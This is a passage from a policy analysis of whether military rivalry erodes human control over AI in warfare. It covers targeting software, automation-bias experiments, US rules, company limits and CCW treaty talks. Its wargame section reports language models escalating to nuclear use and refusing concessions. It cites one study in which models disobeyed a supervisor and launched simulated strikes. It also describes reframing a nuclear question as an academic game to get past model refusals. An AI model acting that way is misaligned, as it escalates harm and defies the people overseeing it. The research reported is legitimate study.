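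Russian military writers identified Ukraine's Delta system as an advantage, and Moscow has been building an equivalent called Svod. *The Autonomous Conductor?* (2026), from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, adds that Russian officers' failure to make timely decisions was one of the motives. Svod is a clear example of one army copying its rival's software to keep up. But both systems mainly show commanders more of the battlefield, and neither is evidence that an army has taken decisions away from commanders.

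### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

Israel's targeting systems have raised the most serious questions about whether people approve attacks in name only. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported on them for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relying largely on anonymous intelligence officers. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said it produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Another system, Lavender, scores people by how likely they are to be militants. Abraham's sources said in April 2024 that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army had approved its use after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time.

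The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. Project Ploughshares notes that this check reportedly amounted to confirming that the person was male. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the people on it were not militants.

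The Israeli army denied this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either version against the army's records. If the officers are right, Gaza is strong evidence that human control over AI can be nominal, but weak evidence that military competition pushes states to give it up, since Israel set its own pace.

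The United States used AI for targeting on a large scale in 2026. In March the Washington Post reported that the Maven Smart System, which ran Anthropic's Claude model, had suggested hundreds of targets during planning for the attack on Iran, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. These numbers show scale and speed, but not how many of the 1,000 targets came from the software, how long officers spent on each one or how often they rejected a suggestion. Without that information, nobody can say whether human control was real.

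The Pentagon made Maven a formal long-term programme the same month. It also requested roughly $54 billion in the 2027 budget for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225 million when it was founded in 2025. Rivalry is part of the case for this spending. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and that the United States "cannot match that learning rate by deliberating". Project Ploughshares quotes the engineer Zena Assaad, who speaks of a "fabricated fear of falling behind". Whether or not the fear is justified, it clearly influences what analysts recommend, though here they recommend experiments in training, not removing officers from decisions.

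### Patriot, Vincennes and Petrov

Older accidents offer better evidence about control, because official inquiries had access to the records. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The operators had little reason to assume that a radar track was hostile, since by the board's count coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or about 4,500 friendly flights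 for each missile.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system, which is sometimes blamed, had correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless reported a descending F-14 fighter. Fogarty blamed stress and said the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected. The display made the mistake easier because it showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. A machine that acted on its own data might have spared the airliner, which is a problem for the case for human control.

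Less than five years earlier, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system had reported five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later admitted that he had not been sure. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, but his report would have informed the people who could.

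The Patriot crews and Petrov all faced a wrong classification by their systems. Petrov had reasons to doubt the warning that did not come from the system, and he was free to act on them. The Patriot crews had a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. The *Vincennes* crew had correct data and still shot down an airliner, so correct data is not enough to prevent such mistakes. None of these cases shows that rivalry causes delegation, because the armed forces involved had already adopted the systems.

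### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews' mistake resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as well tested and trained, and whether the advice was correct. A control group received no advice.

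People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and the way the adviser was described also affected the results. A short training course might therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

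*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the public with people at the US Military Academy and found the military group better calibrated and less prone to automation bias. That is encouraging, but it concerns individual judgment. The paper also notes that senior officers' decisions about how to use a system can cause harm even if no operator shows any bias. An officer with 20 seconds per name may be sceptical and still have no time to check. These experiments measure one way that states could lose control, but they don't test whether rivalry leads to it.

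### Wargames with language models

Researchers have also put language models directly in command. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time run eight fictional nations, each choosing among 27 actions over 14 turns. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. Their escalation score gave −2 points for a de-escalating action, 28 for a violent one and 60 for a nuclear one. Every model escalated at first, often in sudden jumps. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 in a scenario that began at peace. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched any, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them in about 7% of its actions.

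In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, through a war game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, then ran three GPT models through the same game 80 times for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but they were also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were poor stand-ins for real people.

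Those models are now old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Only some scenarios had a deadline.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
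|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. All-out war occurred only three times, so the figures for it should be read with caution. To imitate accidents, Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, and this caused both of the cases involving GPT-5.2. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

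GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, largely because its opponents learned that it would not escalate. Under a deadline it became aggressive and won most games. A defence ministry that compared models by their wins in such a game would have a reason to reject a model that showed restraint. That would put competitive pressure on the choice of software, but this is an inference from Payne's results, and he reports no ministry choosing a model this way.

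Two studies from August 2026 show how much AI models' answers depend on the question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and Scale AI, collected about 380,000 responses from eight models. In crisis scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, though nearly all of these were threats. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models play a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

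Touchent's design also shows why a model's choice in a game is weak evidence of whether a state would delegate to it. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. In that game, launching destroyed the opponent and won without risking retaliation. In all these studies, the researchers gave the model its role before play began. A government would have to decide whether to give a model that role, and its leaders have strong reasons to refuse. Even Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions".

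The games do provide evidence about technical ability and about what might go wrong after delegation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. The results also matter if models only advise, because a commander who receives one recommendation will not know that the same model might have given a different one a minute later.

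The human experts' behavior is the closest these studies come to testing delegation. Lamparth and colleagues asked each team to set rules for a new AI weapon. They told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and they also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the experts recommended. With only 48 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But if the finding holds up, the people who decide how far to trust a weapon may pay too little attention to how well it works.

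## Have national rules, company policies and diplomacy preserved human control?

Commanders may pay too little attention to how well a weapon works, so someone has to check it before it reaches them. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 assigns that check to a small group of senior officials.

### The Pentagon's review

The U.S. Department of Defense requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of purchasing for the second. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must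 stop or ask an operator for further input.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones by firing at objects rather than people. The directive does not cover mines or cyber operations, although a flash war looks most plausible in cyberspace. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest.

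The semi-autonomous category depends on intended use, so a drone that could choose its own targets is exempt from the review if the plan is for an operator to choose them. Commanders may not change that plan without approval, but this safeguard relies on their obedience because nothing in the drone enforces it.

When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). It requires officials to review a weapon, which is useful only if they have the staff and the tests to find problems.

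There is reason to doubt that national rules preserve human control. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, but a congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that projects do not always follow them closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office that oversees those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The Pentagon has also proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

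### Changes to US policy in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that his January memo on AI apparently also removed the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". That probably overstates the memo's legal effect. The memo is better evidence of Hegseth's aims than of the rules in force, because the requirement is in the directive and Liang still described it as established policy in the summer.

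President Trump reopened the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum justifies faster adoption with a version of the race argument, namely that American bureaucracy slowed the armed forces while competitors deployed autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It also calls for systems that people can monitor and correct, and keeps commanders accountable.

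The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether it missed the deadline or finished the work and kept it private. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Horowitz said he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. A defence official quoted in the same article made the common mistake of saying that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop. If the department misdescribes its current policy, its assurances about the next one are less credible.

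A less visible change that may matter more came in April, when the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger part in designating targets, according to internal documents obtained by Bloomberg and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the doctrine as including "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", along with a warning against relying too much on AI output. This would move people from in the loop to on the loop for some steps of targeting. But the doctrine is unpublished, its wording has been reported second-hand, and "actions" could mean anything from moving a camera to launching a missile.

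Hegseth has also proposed a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) presents it as a response to slow purchasing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for naming a commander and 1 October 2027 for the first working version of the command. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if no legislation arrives. The command's job is to field cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. This does not by itself remove anyone from a decision, but it creates a powerful organisation that will measure its success by how many systems it fields.

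### What Congress might require

The Senate Armed Services Committee responded in June with a draft defence bill that would put the directive's review into law. Operators would need ways to supervise and stop a system, the software would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would log failures and near misses in a central repository. The repository would help commanders who rely on bad software learn of mistakes they might otherwise never discover. The committee still supported adoption. Liang notes that it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its bill would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

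The House committee's bill would extend controls to stand-alone targeting software, which the directive does not cover. It would apply to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including software that plans operations and develops targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a big change, because planners in the Iran war were asking software to decide both what to attack and which weapons to use. Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that, NOTUS reports, outdated data had labelled as a military facility. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the mistake, but a review of the missile would not have caught an error in a database.

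Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) goes furthest in restricting jammed weapons. An uncrewed weapon that lost its link could continue attacking a target a person had already selected, but could not pick a new one. American drones would then work roughly as Ukraine's did in Operation Spiderweb, while Russia could still send weapons like the V2U. This would be a real military disadvantage for the United States. The Senate committee based its text mainly on a different bill, and in the summer Liang thought even that text faced an uncertain path through Congress.

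### What AI companies will allow

Google was the first large AI company to refuse this kind of work. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The company let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. In April 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a classified agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". According to an analysis from Fudan University, the contract also states that the models should not serve autonomous weapons "lacking appropriate human supervision and control". That wording resembles the Pentagon's own standard, so it may add little.

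OpenAI also loosened its limits on military use, and did so faster. Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications until January 2024. By December of that year it was working with Anduril on defences against drones. Human Rights Watch reports that the company agreed to "any lawful use" in February 2026.

Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon but refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but did not rule them out for ever. On 27 February Hegseth directed that the company be designated a "supply-chain risk", a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court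 upheld a parallel designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

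Even if Anthropic wins, its refusal protects only a small part of human control. The company objected to weapons that act with no human involved, but its model Claude was suggesting and ranking targets for the attack on Iran at about the time of the dispute. Company limits of this kind do not prevent an officer from approving a list of targets too quickly.

Company policies are also easy to get around. The Fudan analysis observes that a military which uses several suppliers' models weakens each supplier's power to enforce its own policy. NSPM-11 tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against this policy. Competition between companies has therefore weakened the limits they set, as the race argument predicts for states, because a firm that insists on its limits loses the contract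 to another supplier.

### Voluntary declarations

In 2023 the United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Signatories promise to test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had signed by late 2024, but China, Russia and India had not.

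A series of summits called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, tried to include more of the rivals. At the 2023 summit in The Hague, China and the United States both endorsed a general call to action. The hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states backed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña signed its declaration, and that neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments there as caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

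None of these texts is legally binding. They may still help armies that want to be careful by giving them a common list of good practices. But they have been a poor check on rivalry, since the major powers' support fell as the promises became more specific.

### Who wants a treaty

States and campaigners disagree about whether binding rules should replace these promises.

| Party | Position | Main reason |
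|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary guidelines | Existing law is enough, and precise weapons may spare civilians |
| Russia | No negotiations on new rules | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its form of control |
| India | A treaty is premature; talks belong in the CCW | Other forums would leave out military powers |
| Israel | No new binding rules | Existing law is enough, and autonomy may reduce civilian harm |
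| China | Ban a narrow class of weapons | Stop uncontrollable weapons but keep other military uses |
| UK government | No new binding rules | Existing law already holds people responsible |
| House of Lords committee (2023) | An international instrument, and no AI in nuclear command | Public confidence requires limits |
| NATO | Principles of responsible use | Allies need to work together and keep up with rivals |
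| EU | Parliament wants a ban on weapons without human control; governments differ | Parliament wants a person to make decisions to kill |
| Austria and many Latin American states | A binding treaty | Humans must keep control over force |
| ICRC and UN Secretary-General | A binding treaty with bans and restrictions | Danger to civilians, and moral objections to machines that kill |
| Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch | A binding treaty | Machines cannot understand people or answer for killing them |
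| Stuart Russell and other AI researchers | Ban offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | Cheap weapons would spread and start an arms race |

China's proposed ban is further from the campaigners' position than it sounds. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, China described the weapons it had in mind as lethal, free of human involvement for their whole task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in whom they kill, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five conditions, the ban would exempt a drone with an off switch, and it probably wouldn't cover any weapon that an army would want to buy.

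In 2015, Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and thousands of others signed an open letter that made the race argument before most governments did. They warned that an arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if one major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, and concluded that states should agree on a ban before the race began. That is harder now that Russia has fielded the V2U. The public may be on their side. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries around the start of 2021, 61% opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war after reading that these select and attack targets "without human intervention", though opinion may have shifted since.

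### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The First Committee decides by majority vote, but its resolutions are not binding. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can produce binding law, and its 128 parties were due to meet in Geneva three weeks later. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who would chair the relevant committee, had proposed a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

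Under the CCW's consensus rule, one objection is enough to stop a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. They make up a large majority of the convention's parties, if all 98 belong to it.

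Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of the last night. He favours a treaty, but the sequence of drafts makes his point without much help:

- On Friday afternoon the text called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to define.
- As supporters of a treaty made concessions, this became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements.
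- By about 2:00 on Saturday, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

States adopted the result at about 4:30 on 21 November. A group of experts, which must again work by consensus, now has until 2028 to draft an instrument whose legal force is undecided. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Under consensus, a state that is content with no agreement can wait for the states that want one to weaken its terms.

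Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as the states that banned anti-personnel mines did in 1997. That treaty made mines disreputable even in some armies whose countries never joined. But rivalry can undo such a ban. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty because of the Russian threat. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, China or the United States would face the same pressure, probably sooner, because software is easier to hide than a minefield.

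### Nuclear command

The clearest agreement between rivals concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia has made no equivalent public pledge.

American law supports the statement only in part. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Biden's administration had also barred agencies from using AI to remove human involvement from actions critical to those decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind that rule "and associated guidance", which appears to include the rule, though a classified annex may have replaced it. The Senate committee's bill would ban AI from any decision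 to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting too.

Wider agreement has been difficult. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The first version of the American-led political declaration, in February 2023, included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that states signed that November left it out.

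Almost nobody argues for letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin came close in a 2019 essay for War on the Rocks, proposing an American "dead hand" because faster missiles might leave a president too little time to respond. The case for AI in early warning is stronger. Software could compare satellite and radar data in seconds, leaving leaders more of the few minutes they have to decide. In 1983, it might also have identified sunlight on clouds as the cause of the false alarm, so that Petrov would not have had to guess.

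The main objection is that no one has data from a real nuclear attack to train such software on. False alarms would also be far more common than attacks. If a system mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack, and its sensors record 10,000 harmless events, it will raise ten false alarms. Each will reach officers who have learned that the system is right 99.9% of the time. A human would still make the final decision, as Biden and Xi agreed, but based on a warning that the human could not check. The Biden-Xi statement does not mention warning systems.

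So rivals can agree on a limit, at least when they give up little by doing so. Neither leader wanted to hand over the power to launch, so in the two-state game each side already stood to lose by delegating. The statement may still be useful. If each state would keep human approval as long as it expected the other to, a public promise gives each more reason to expect this, even without inspections. For conventional weapons, the military gain from delegating is larger, and the United States and China have made no comparable promise about them.
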